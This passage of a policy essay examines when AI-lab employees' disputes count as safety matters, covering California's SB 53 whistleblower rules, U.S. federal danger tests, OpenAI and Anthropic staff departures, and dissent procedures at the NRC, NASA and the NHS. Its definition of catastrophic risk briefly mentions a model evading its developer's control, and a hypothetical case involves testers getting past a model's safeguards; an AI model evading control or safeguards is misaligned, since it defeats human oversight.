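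LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that courts could read "covered employee" broadly or narrowly. A broad reading might cover a large share of a lab's staff, since anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that someone steals the weights. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its specialists in catastrophic risk. The researcher in the invented case, who tests models for dangerous abilities, would probably be covered, but a colleague on the product team who noticed the same shortened test might not be.

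The danger itself has to fit several definitions at once. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
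- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators excluded risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

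An earlier draft of the bill had a higher casualty threshold but was otherwise looser. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which any employee of a developer could report a "critical risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people. That version also listed cyberattacks without requiring the model to act unsupervised.

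The ban on punishing reports of broken rules also covers reports that a large frontier developer broke its own safety framework. These developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee, covered or not, may report either violation to the government or a superior, because California's general whistleblower statute protects everyone who reports a violation with reasonable cause.

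Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be large enough to have these duties, though more companies probably qualify now.

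The two clauses of California's law set different standards of belief. An employee can use the anonymous channel if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or violation. The main clause, also reproduced on FindLaw, protects an employee from punishment only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. This stricter standard applies to reports to the employee's own superior as well as to every report to an outside authority.

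LawAI explains that this leaves a gap. Someone who honestly files a weak report, and whose identity then comes out, has used the channel properly but has no claim under the main clause. Companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid them from trying to.

An employee who has a claim is in a fairly strong position. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules, so for a company of this size the employee's lawsuit is a larger threat than the retaliation fine.

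### The federal danger test

Federal civil servants have worked under a similar threshold for decades. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The statute, as published on GovInfo, excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes they are evidence of one of those wrongs or dangers. An employee who only disagrees with a lawful policy is therefore not protected, but one who discloses such a danger is, even if a lawful policy caused it.

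Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, spent years establishing that point. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too little money and too few officers to protect the public. The Interior Department dismissed her the following July. The board that hears civil servants' appeals said her remarks concerned a policy question on which reasonable people might differ, and denied them protection.

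In 2008 the Federal Circuit ruled that the board had applied the test for gross mismanagement, which requires an error that reasonable people could not debate. Danger to the public is a separate ground with its own test. Judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify, and near-term harm counts for much more than distant harm. The court took two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An environmental official who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment gets no protection, but a nuclear engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does.

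The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, and in *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) the judges considered each of Chambers's statements separately. She had said accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The judges protected that statement because it named a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already happened. They did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, although she argued that the lack of money had caused the shortage of officers.

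The three factors are sensible, but the case is poor evidence that a threshold lets staff know in advance whether a concern will qualify. Chambers waited more than six years to learn that a remark about traffic accidents qualified. During that time, the board's two members applied the corrected test to the same remarks and disagreed about whether any of them qualified.

### Applying the tests to a launch date

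Suppose the AI company's staff had the rights of civil servants, and the researcher objected to the earlier launch date because it cut the test from ten days to three. Timing would be the researcher's strongest factor, since the launch is close. The seriousness of the harm would depend on what the model could help someone break into, and a hospital network would count for more than one person's email. Likelihood is the researcher's weak point, because the safeguards won't necessarily fail just because nobody has spent long trying to get around them. Chambers could cite more accidents as well as having two officers where there should have been four, while the researcher can cite only the shortened test.

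The complaint might qualify if it were more detailed. The Federal Circuit cited earlier cases in which employees had warned of harm still to come. In one, a body armour designer won protection after warning that real mines greatly exceeded the threat the Army had told him to design for. In another, an employee won at least a hearing after objecting to a plan to hand responsibility for the safe transport of nuclear materials to people without the right training. If the researcher wrote that the standard questions leave out the methods people had used to defeat the last model's safeguards, the complaint would closely resemble the designer's. The threshold is useful here because it gives people a reason to write down exactly what they know.

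| What the researcher reports | Federal danger test | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company rushes its launches | No: general criticism | No |
| This test went from ten days to three | Probably not: no harm identified | Only if the published framework set the length |
| The short test omits methods that beat the last model's safeguards | Perhaps | Not as a danger, if a user directs the break-in |
| Testers got past the safeguards and the launch is going ahead | Probably | Not as a danger, if a user directs the break-in |
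| The company published a false account of the test | Yes, as a broken law | Yes, if materially misleading |

Under SB 53, even a proven flaw might not qualify as a danger. The test was meant to show whether the model would help a user break into computer systems, and LawAI notes that the act does not cover attacks directed by a person, whatever their scale. An attack by an AI agent acting without meaningful oversight would count if it could do enough damage. The researcher's best chance to report a problem might come on launch day, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by then. If the company described tests that never took place, any employee could report it.

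### The federal and New York bills

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would set a lower bar, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It would protect reports about violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a superior or to Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief in either case.

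The bill had not advanced since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2025), a tracking page updated in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals in August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

AIWI wants the bill to pass but objects to its wording about an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this wording imposes a double burden, since the employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly. An employer could cite almost any response as a defence. In the case of the shortened test, the manager could say that the three days of testing were the response. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out violations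 of state AI laws, so a report that a company had broken SB 53 would get no federal protection on that ground.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, in December 2025. Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year* says that negotiations weakened the act before she signed it. The state's general whistleblower law may matter more for employees who want to report a danger. LawAI says that this law covers contractors as well as employees, and that it applies to significant harm to even one person.

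### Objections and replies

Many of the risks that worry AI employees break no law, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained. Defenders of SB 53 can fairly reply that the act covers lawful dangers if they are grave enough and turns a company's published commitments into legal duties. LawAI, which criticizes much of the act, counts both as major advances. But the company writes the framework that contains those commitments. If the framework requires a test but doesn't set its length, a manager can cut the test to three days without violating it. Companies now have a legal reason to leave such details open, since whatever they specify becomes binding.

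Critics also say the threshold is far too high. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicts endless litigation over them. LawAI worries that people will keep quiet because nobody can calculate whether a novel risk would kill 49 people or 51. It adds that a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events might not meet the single-incident rule.

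Some of the criticism goes too far. A covered employee can report a danger before any harm occurs. Luskin writes as if a critical safety incident had to happen first, but legislators used that term to define who is covered. LawAI considers the act's "reasonable cause" standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law, while Luskin says the act demands more than the usual standard of belief. The objection to the numerical thresholds is much stronger. An employee can reasonably believe that a model is dangerous without any basis for estimating the deaths, and I can find no argument for a company to ignore a credible risk to 40 people.

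The complaint that few employees are covered has a partial answer. LawAI grants that the people responsible for handling serious incidents are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. Other employees can still report broken rules, and Luskin notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that offend public policy. The lack of coverage for contractors is a larger gap, because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for faults. A court might treat some long-term contractors as employees, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers to consider making sure that contractors follow compliant practices too. Outside evaluation organizations can't argue that they are employees. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators cut protections for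 these organizations at the last minute, and a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep them from reporting even a catastrophic risk.

These critics mostly want to lower the threshold rather than remove it. Gitau and colleagues recommend that Congress adopt the phrase used for civil servants, "a substantial and specific danger", partly because courts have spent three decades interpreting it. This view is still narrow, but it is easier to defend than a rule that starts at 50 casualties.

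Even the lower threshold works badly for early warnings, which are rarely specific. The body armour designer, whom defenders can cite, was able to describe a danger in detail before it hurt anyone because he already knew how powerful the mines were. The manager cut seven days that the researcher would have spent looking for ways around the safeguards, which was the researcher's best chance of finding a specific danger to report. If the company wrote the length of each test into its framework, shortening a test would break a rule, but this would help only with tests whose length someone had thought to specify.

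## The broad view, on which disputes over honesty, resources and review count

On the broad view, a dispute can be a safety matter before anyone can point to a danger, because it may concern something people need in order to find dangers. On this view, the seven missing days are the subject of the researcher's complaint, rather than a gap in it as they would be on the narrow view.

The argument has three steps:

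1. People who decide whether to release a model, or how to guard it, rely on accurate information, on staff and computing power to find out what they don't know, and on reviews that happen whether or not anyone expects trouble.
2. If one of these fails, they can make a dangerous decision without noticing.
3. A dispute about whether one of them has failed therefore bears on safety, even if every model the company has today is harmless.

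This is the dependence argument. Hardly anyone would deny that safety decisions rely on these things. But "bears on" doesn't specify how much, and a decision can rely heavily on one fact and only slightly on many others. The argument's strength depends on whether the dispute is about honesty, resources or review.

### A chief executive the directors don't believe

Toner and McCauley applied the argument to honesty. When McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" that its nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. According to Piedmont Exedra, which covered her video testimony in May 2026, she thought this structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By the time of the dismissal, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she said the stakes were about to get much higher. Her concern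 was therefore largely about decisions the board had yet to make, and it didn't depend on a model being dangerous.

The dependence argument is persuasive for a board. If Altman did misreport which GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved, the directors were relying on false information to oversee releases. The argument would hold whether he had lied or misremembered, so a company could check whether the information was accurate without first judging anyone's character.

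McCauley described several "buckets of concerns", including a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's alleged dishonesty. Some of the alleged lies may have had nothing to do with safety. The directors had to guess that if Altman misled people about other matters, he would also mislead the board about safety. That guess is reasonable if they had no other way of finding out, but it is less necessary for someone who can check a claim directly, as Murati did.

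### Computing power and staff

Leike resigned in May 2024 over resources for his Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In his resignation posts on X, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

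Leike treated computing power as a safety question because his team's research was one of the ways OpenAI would learn whether it could control later systems. On the narrow view, he had little to report, since he did not allege that a current model was dangerous and a company can usually change its own budget without breaking the law.

The dependence argument is weaker for computing power than for honesty. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, and the team might have used its full share and found nothing. Other teams wanted the same chips, some for safety work. OpenAI's promise helps Leike's case because the company's records would show whether the team got what it was promised, even if people never agree on how much it deserved.

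Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made a similar complaint about staff. She testified that in late 2024 OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The company let members look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. She said it would be hard to achieve the company's mission "without that kind of work being done". Piedmont Exedra reported that the Superalignment team ended at about the same time, though OpenAI had disbanded it in May. Companies sometimes move work when they close a team, so Kolter's figure of about 200 people working on safety partly answers Campbell's complaint, but it doesn't establish that any of them took over her team's work.

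Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. That answer is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint, since his team wanted more computing power for safety research and somebody had to pay for it. Commercial deals can supply the computing power that safety work lacks, which makes it harder to say which budget disputes are about safety.

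### A skipped review of a harmless model

Campbell's objection to the early release of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch reported, was about precedent, so it would stand even if the model posed almost no danger. Nobody can be sure a model is harmless before it is reviewed, so when a release skips review and goes well, that is partly luck. A manager in a hurry can later cite that release to justify skipping review of a much more capable model.

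There isn't much evidence that this happened at OpenAI. The India release came before Altman's disputed statement to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but two episodes are too few to show a trend, and GPT-4 Turbo apparently got its review.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a stricter view of skipped reviews as an expert witness for Musk. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. His answer also depended on Molo's assumptions, including the doubtful one that the model was released without a safety review.

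A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities. He was right on this question, because anyone can see that a chief executive shouldn't give false reasons for skipping a required review. Technical knowledge matters in deciding which models need a review, and a careful company might exempt some updates like GPT-4 Turbo. If the deployment safety board grants the exemption and writes down why, the next manager can't cite it as permission to skip the board. Campbell's argument works best against exceptions that the reviewers never agreed to. In those cases it is stronger than the arguments from honesty or resources, because anyone with the records can check which releases went ahead without a review.

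### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024, is the best-known statement by AI employees that safety complaints should not have to allege a crime. It also says that AI companies have a lot of information that outsiders lack about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and only weak obligations to share it.

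They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

The letter supports the broad view less than it might seem to. Its signatories objected to a test based on illegality, and protecting reports of serious but lawful danger, as SB 53 now does for some employees, could meet that objection. The letter does not commit them to treating every dispute about honesty or budgets as a safety matter. But they did not define "risk-related" concerns, and the phrase could include Leike's complaint about computing power. A company that accepted all four commitments would still need someone to decide which criticism was about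 risk.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon took about the broadest view possible. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

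Coxon did not allege any specific lapse at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the race to force it to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been there four months, which limits what he could have seen. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so it's hard to argue that money motivated him.

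Mills does not mention him trying an internal channel before he resigned. Neither does ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), which covers a television interview with him. He did say that people across the company talked informally about the big risks, perhaps twice a week. It isn't obvious what he could have reported through a formal channel. He did not allege a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and even under the company's broader unpublished policy, an investigator could hardly have ruled on whether the whole industry was moving too fast.

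Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which reported the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). According to the blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the company later sent CBS a statement saying it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

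Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). paddo quotes him telling CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon told ABC News that Amodei's proposal was "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". paddo was less impressed, because Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon never said what people should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon had suggested the ban, though he gave few details.

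By then Coxon and his former employer agreed about most of the danger, but they still disagreed about whether a company that believes in the danger should keep building. If that counts as an internal safety matter, it is hard to think of a strategic disagreement at an AI company that wouldn't.

### If everything counts, the label sorts nothing

Critics of the broad view can object that the dependence argument, as stated, has no limit and would turn almost every management conflict into a safety matter. Every decision at an AI company affects what somebody knows, what somebody can spend or how carefully somebody checks. A hiring freeze leaves fewer people to test models. A quarrel over pay may drive out the one engineer who understands the monitoring system. Subscription prices affect revenue, which pays for the computing power that Leike's team needed.

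People who want to move faster can use the argument too. Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". By that reasoning, staying ahead of less careful competitors is a safety measure. The manager who cut the test from ten days to three could therefore say that the earlier launch was the safer choice, and the researcher would say the opposite. Since both would call the dispute a safety matter, the label wouldn't help the company decide who should look into it.

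Such a broad label would probably do harm in practice. The few people able to judge a test plan would spend their weeks reading complaints about promotions and budgets. Anyone who had caught a colleague in a lie could demand a safety investigation, and people in personal feuds would be tempted to do so. Staff would soon stop taking the label seriously, and the researcher's email about the seven missing days would get as little attention as everything else.

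### Tying the dispute to a decision

The best reply is to limit the argument, so that a dispute counts as a safety matter only if someone can name a safety decision that relies on the disputed point. The decision must be about testing, releasing, restricting or securing a model, and there must be a reason the person making it might decide differently if the disputed point turned out the other way. This excludes a dispute over the price of a subscription, because no such decision depends on the price, but still includes the dispute over the shortened test, because whoever approves the launch is assuming that three days were enough.

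| Dispute | Disputed point | Safety decision that relies on it | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-day test | Whether three days can reveal weak safeguards | Releasing the model | Yes |
| The manager's interruptions | How the manager treats the researcher | None, unless they kept a finding from being heard | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | What OpenAI's lawyers had said | Whether to skip the review | Yes |
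| GPT-4 in India | Whether a release can go ahead of its review | That release | Yes |
| Leike's computing power | Whether his team had enough | None that he named | Not yet |
| Coxon's resignation | Whether AI companies should be racing | None that he named | No |

This answers most of the objection, as well as the manager's claim that speed is safer. The manager would have to name the competitor and explain how beating it to release makes anyone safer, and others could then check the claim.

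To pass this test, the directors who dismissed Altman would have had to identify a decision that depended on his honesty. Saying "We can't trust him" would not have been enough. They could have passed by saying, if it was true, "We approve releases based on what he tells us, and he told us a committee had approved two changes that it hadn't." The board gave OpenAI's staff no example of this kind in November 2023.

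Leike's case is more awkward because it is one of the broad view's best-known examples, and the limit seems to exclude it. He could have met the limit by naming a system that OpenAI planned to build on the assumption that his team would have found a way to control it. Replying that some future decision would surely rely on the research isn't enough, since the same is true of the hiring freeze. People who hold the broad view have to accept either that some serious complaints about resources won't count as safety matters or that the limit is looser than it looks.

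Coxon's complaint fails the test as he made it, although it concerned a far greater danger than anything else in the table. According to paddo, he wrote that the final stage of AI development shouldn't be "launched from a private company's Slack", so he presumably didn't think an internal investigation could settle the matter either. But he also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If Anthropic had decided to start a particular training run or shorten a particular test because it overestimated a competitor, a safety decision would have rested on a disputed point that someone inside the company could have checked.

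Employees often won't be able to name the decision, because executives make many such decisions in meetings that junior staff don't attend. A pretraining researcher may know that a claim about a competitor is wrong but not who is relying on it. The limit is fair to such people only if whoever receives the complaint has to find out which decisions rely on the disputed point before calling the dispute a business matter.

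## The view that one dispute can carry several labels

On a third view, a dispute usually contains several claims, and each can be true or false regardless of the others. An organization should therefore separate the claim about danger from the quarrel around it and give each to someone able to judge it, without making either wait for the other. This differs from the narrow and broad views, which both classify the whole dispute as either a safety matter or not, because the organization doesn't pick one label at the start.

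The researcher's email is easy to divide. The safety review body would handle the seven missing days of testing, and the personnel office would handle the paragraph about the manager's interruptions. Whether three days of testing are enough and whether the manager is a bully are separate questions, so the researcher and the colleague who saw a personality clash could both be right.

The main argument for splitting a complaint under several labels is that it limits the harm from a wrong first guess. A company that picks only one label and gets it wrong never looks into the other issue. If it treats a danger as a quarrel, it may release a model with weak safeguards, whereas treating a quarrel as a danger mostly wastes reviewers' time.

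OpenAI normally allows 30 days for an update on a misconduct report, and a model can launch well within that time. If reviewers wait for a finding about the manager's behaviour before they assess the safety claim, their answer may come too late to be useful. An employee who complains about bullying also shouldn't have to wait until a technical argument is settled.

Mira Murati's complaint about Altman could have carried two labels, since it concerned both his management and a safety review. One person could have checked whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the review while another looked into how Altman treated his executives.

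### How the law treats a mixed complaint

Section 1317AADA of Australia's Corporations Act removes whistleblower protection from a disclosure only "to the extent that" it concerns a personal work-related grievance, so the rest of a mixed complaint can keep its protection. A grievance is personal if it is about the employee's own job and affects them personally. The exclusion doesn't apply if the information also has significant implications for the company beyond the employee, or if it concerns certain serious matters, such as danger to the public.

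Employers have copied the distinction into their own rules. The *Policy Statement* (2020) of FKG Group, an Australian company, lists typical grievances, such as conflict with a colleague or a decision about promotion, pay or discipline. Under the policy, a report containing a grievance still qualifies if it also includes information about misconduct.

Grievances that involve victimisation can also qualify despite the exclusion, according to Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), so an employee whom the company punishes for an earlier report can report the punishment. Hall Payne's *Whistleblower protections in the private sector* notes that discrimination, workplace safety or employment law may protect someone whose grievance falls outside the act. The employee needs reasonable grounds for suspicion but doesn't have to act in good faith, so disliking the manager doesn't disqualify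 them.

In two cases in 2025, Federal Court judges clarified which allegations count as disclosures of an "improper state of affairs". McCullough Robertson's *Whistleblower protections unpacked* (2025) reports that in a case against the mining company Neometals, allegations of fraud, significant safety risks and poor governance counted. Allegations of insubordination did not, nor did warnings about strategic or commercial risk unrelated to governance or legal compliance.

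According to Clayton Utz's *Recent insights on the whistleblowing protections under the Corporations Act*, the court in Neometals held that information doesn't qualify for protection if it would not engage or assist the functions of a federal regulator. This may be a problem for AI employees, because it is hard to say which Australian regulator would act on a shortened model test. The researcher would probably do better to allege a danger to the public than an improper state of affairs.

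Britain has no exclusion for grievances and relies on a public-interest test. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Whistleblowing Court of Appeal provides guidance on the public interest test*, before Parliament added the test in 2013, lawyers worried that people were using whistleblowing claims to pursue private disputes about their contracts. A worker must now reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed type of wrongdoing, such as breach of a legal obligation or danger to anyone's health or safety.

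The Court of Appeal interpreted the test in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* in 2017. Nurmohamed worked for a firm of estate agents and had told his employer that someone was manipulating its internal accounts, which reduced the bonuses of about 100 senior managers, including his own. He won, although he plainly had money at stake. Stevens & Bolton's *Whistleblowing* explains that he had to believe at the time that the disclosure was in the public interest, and that this belief had to be reasonable, but that he didn't have to be right. The judges approved four factors as a guide:

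- how many people's interests the disclosure served
- what those interests were, and how badly the wrongdoing affected them
- what kind of wrongdoing it was, with deliberate acts counting for more than accidents
- who the alleged wrongdoer was, since the public has more interest in a large or prominent organization

The kind of interest at stake matters more than the number of people affected. According to Doyle Clayton's *When is a Whistleblowing Disclosure in the Public Interest?*, even a complaint about the worker's own contract can have features that make it reasonable to consider it in the public interest. The court also said that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive.

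Recital 22 of the 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive, which is non-binding, says that member states may send reports of interpersonal grievances to other procedures if the grievance affects only the person reporting it. That would cover the complaint about the manager's interruptions, but a shortened test could affect people outside the company, so the recital doesn't justify diverting the whole email.

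### The researcher's email in Australia and Britain

Suppose the AI company employed the researcher in one of these two countries, and the complaint grew over the following weeks.

| Part of the complaint | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The test went from ten days to three | Not a personal grievance; protected if there are reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or public danger | Protected if the researcher reasonably believes it tends to show likely danger or a breach of law |
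| The short test omits methods that beat the last model's safeguards | Stronger grounds to suspect danger | Stronger grounds, and a clear public interest |
| The manager talks over the researcher | Excluded | Unlikely to qualify |
| The manager talks over anyone who reports a fault | Perhaps, because of the implications for the company | Perhaps, if it helps to conceal a danger |
| The researcher gets a poor review for sending the email | Outside the exclusion, as victimisation | Grounds for a claim, if the email was protected |

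In both countries, the paragraph about interruptions doesn't cancel whatever protection the rest of the email has. The recipient may matter more, because an Australian employee has to tell a company officer, a senior manager or someone the company has authorized to receive such reports, and the manager who cut the test may not be senior enough. A British employee can simply tell the employer.

Employees can make the division easier by putting disclosures and grievances in separate documents. In *The Environmental Group Ltd v Bowd* (2019), which the Federal Court of Australia decided days before the Australian exclusion took effect, a chief executive had reported financial irregularities to the board and alleged fraud to the corporate regulator, while a letter from his lawyers recorded his grievances. Angry people rarely separate the two so carefully, so the recipient will usually have to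 do it.

These laws govern whether the company may punish the researcher. They don't require anyone to find out whether three days of testing are enough.

### The nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions

*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found that many serve mainly to let leaders know that someone disagrees. Some agencies have a procedure for resolving the disagreement, and these are mostly agencies where dissent concerns technical questions.

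The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has one of the more detailed procedures for internal disputes. Its directive (NRC, 2023) defines a differing professional opinion as disagreement with an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission. Staff who object to a draft use a separate "non-concurrence" process. The agency does not accept personnel grievances, and it sends allegations of misconduct or reprisal to its inspector general. It also rejects anonymous submissions, though it may refer them elsewhere. It does not reopen questions it has already considered unless the employee has significant new information.

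Under the 2023 directive, a case went through these steps:

1. The employee normally tried to resolve the matter informally, then filed a form setting out the agency's position, the objection, its safety significance and the likely consequences of doing nothing. The agency told employees to avoid names and derogatory remarks.
2. A programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screened the form, ideally within ten business days. If they rejected it, the programme manager had to give reasons and suggest other routes. The manager could also try once more for an informal settlement.
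3. A panel, normally of three people, examined the objection. The employee could propose members, and the chair could not be the employee's supervisor or the supervisor's own boss. The panel asked the employee to agree to a summary of the issues and was told to disregard the employee's motives and qualifications.
4. The panel sent its recommendations to the head of the office that had issued the disputed position, who normally made the decision and had to explain it in writing.
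5. An employee who disagreed could appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors could not appeal.

An NRC employee who had written the researcher's email would have had to raise the issues in its last paragraph elsewhere. The panel would not have had to decide whether the manager was rude or whether resentment had prompted the complaint. The fourth step is the weak point, because an office head could reject an independent panel's advice about the office's own position.

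The procedure was also slow. The agency aimed to decide within 135 business days, more than six months, and allowed further months for an appeal. In 2024 Congress told the agency to keep the effort and delay in proportion to how much the disagreement mattered for safety.

The NRC responded by rating each issue as low, medium or high significance, a change it described to Congress in July 2025. Staff record and close the low ones, review the medium ones and transfer the high ones to other procedures for urgent risks. The agency also abolished appeals. It reported that employees had filed 63 opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome.

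That record is weaker evidence against appeals than it appears. Superiors may have upheld 24 decisions because the decisions were right, or because they were reluctant to overrule their own office heads. A single reversal could also justify the effort spent on the other appeals if it concerned a serious fault. About 40 percent of these employees cared enough to appeal despite having little chance of success.

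The agency introduced the revised process in March 2026 and now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). People assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials of the faster non-concurrence process, staff took an average of 7.5 business days.

Even the new target of 11 business days might be too slow for the researcher, since that is more than two weeks and the test has already shrunk to three days. A company that adopted this procedure would have to hold the launch while the panel worked. The significance rating is a larger problem, because someone has to decide how dangerous the issue is before the panel examines it, and a low rating closes the case. The researcher wanted the seven days to find out how serious the weakness was.

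### NASA's formal dissent

NASA lets the dissenter make more of that judgement. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual thinks is against the agency's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. Older training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, also required a sound rationale and a specific request that managers record and resolve the dissent. Employees were not supposed to file one if they merely preferred another option or could live with a decision they disliked.

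At NASA, the dissenter and the decision maker first try to settle the dispute informally. If they can't, they jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They send this document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case, they can present the dispute orally and write it up later. The managers record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal to higher levels, up to the NASA Administrator.

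Specialists called technical authorities guide the process. They cover engineering, safety and health, and their line of authority is separate from that of the project's managers. NASA adopted this arrangement after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. It handles personal complaints through a different grievance system, with its own informal and formal stages and fact finders.

The joint document would suit the dispute over the shortened test. The manager and the researcher agree that the test went from ten days to three and that the company's framework doesn't specify a length. Writing that down would leave only the question of whether three days are enough, and they could ask a senior engineer in a meeting the same day. But two people who have got on badly for months may struggle to write anything together. The dissenter also has to be willing to challenge the manager openly, so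 some employees would need an anonymous route as well.

### Speaking-up cases in the English health service

Organizations in England's National Health Service (NHS) have Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who hear staff concerns about anything that gets in the way of good care. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) explains that these concerns range from patient safety to colleagues' behaviour. Guardians record the elements of each case, and one case can have several.

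Guardians received 37,770 cases in the year to March 2026, according to National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

| Element | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety or quality | 6,618 | 17.5% |
| Worker safety or wellbeing | 15,367 | 40.7% |
| Bullying or harassment | 6,507 | 17.2% |
| Inappropriate attitudes or behaviour | 15,602 | 41.3% |

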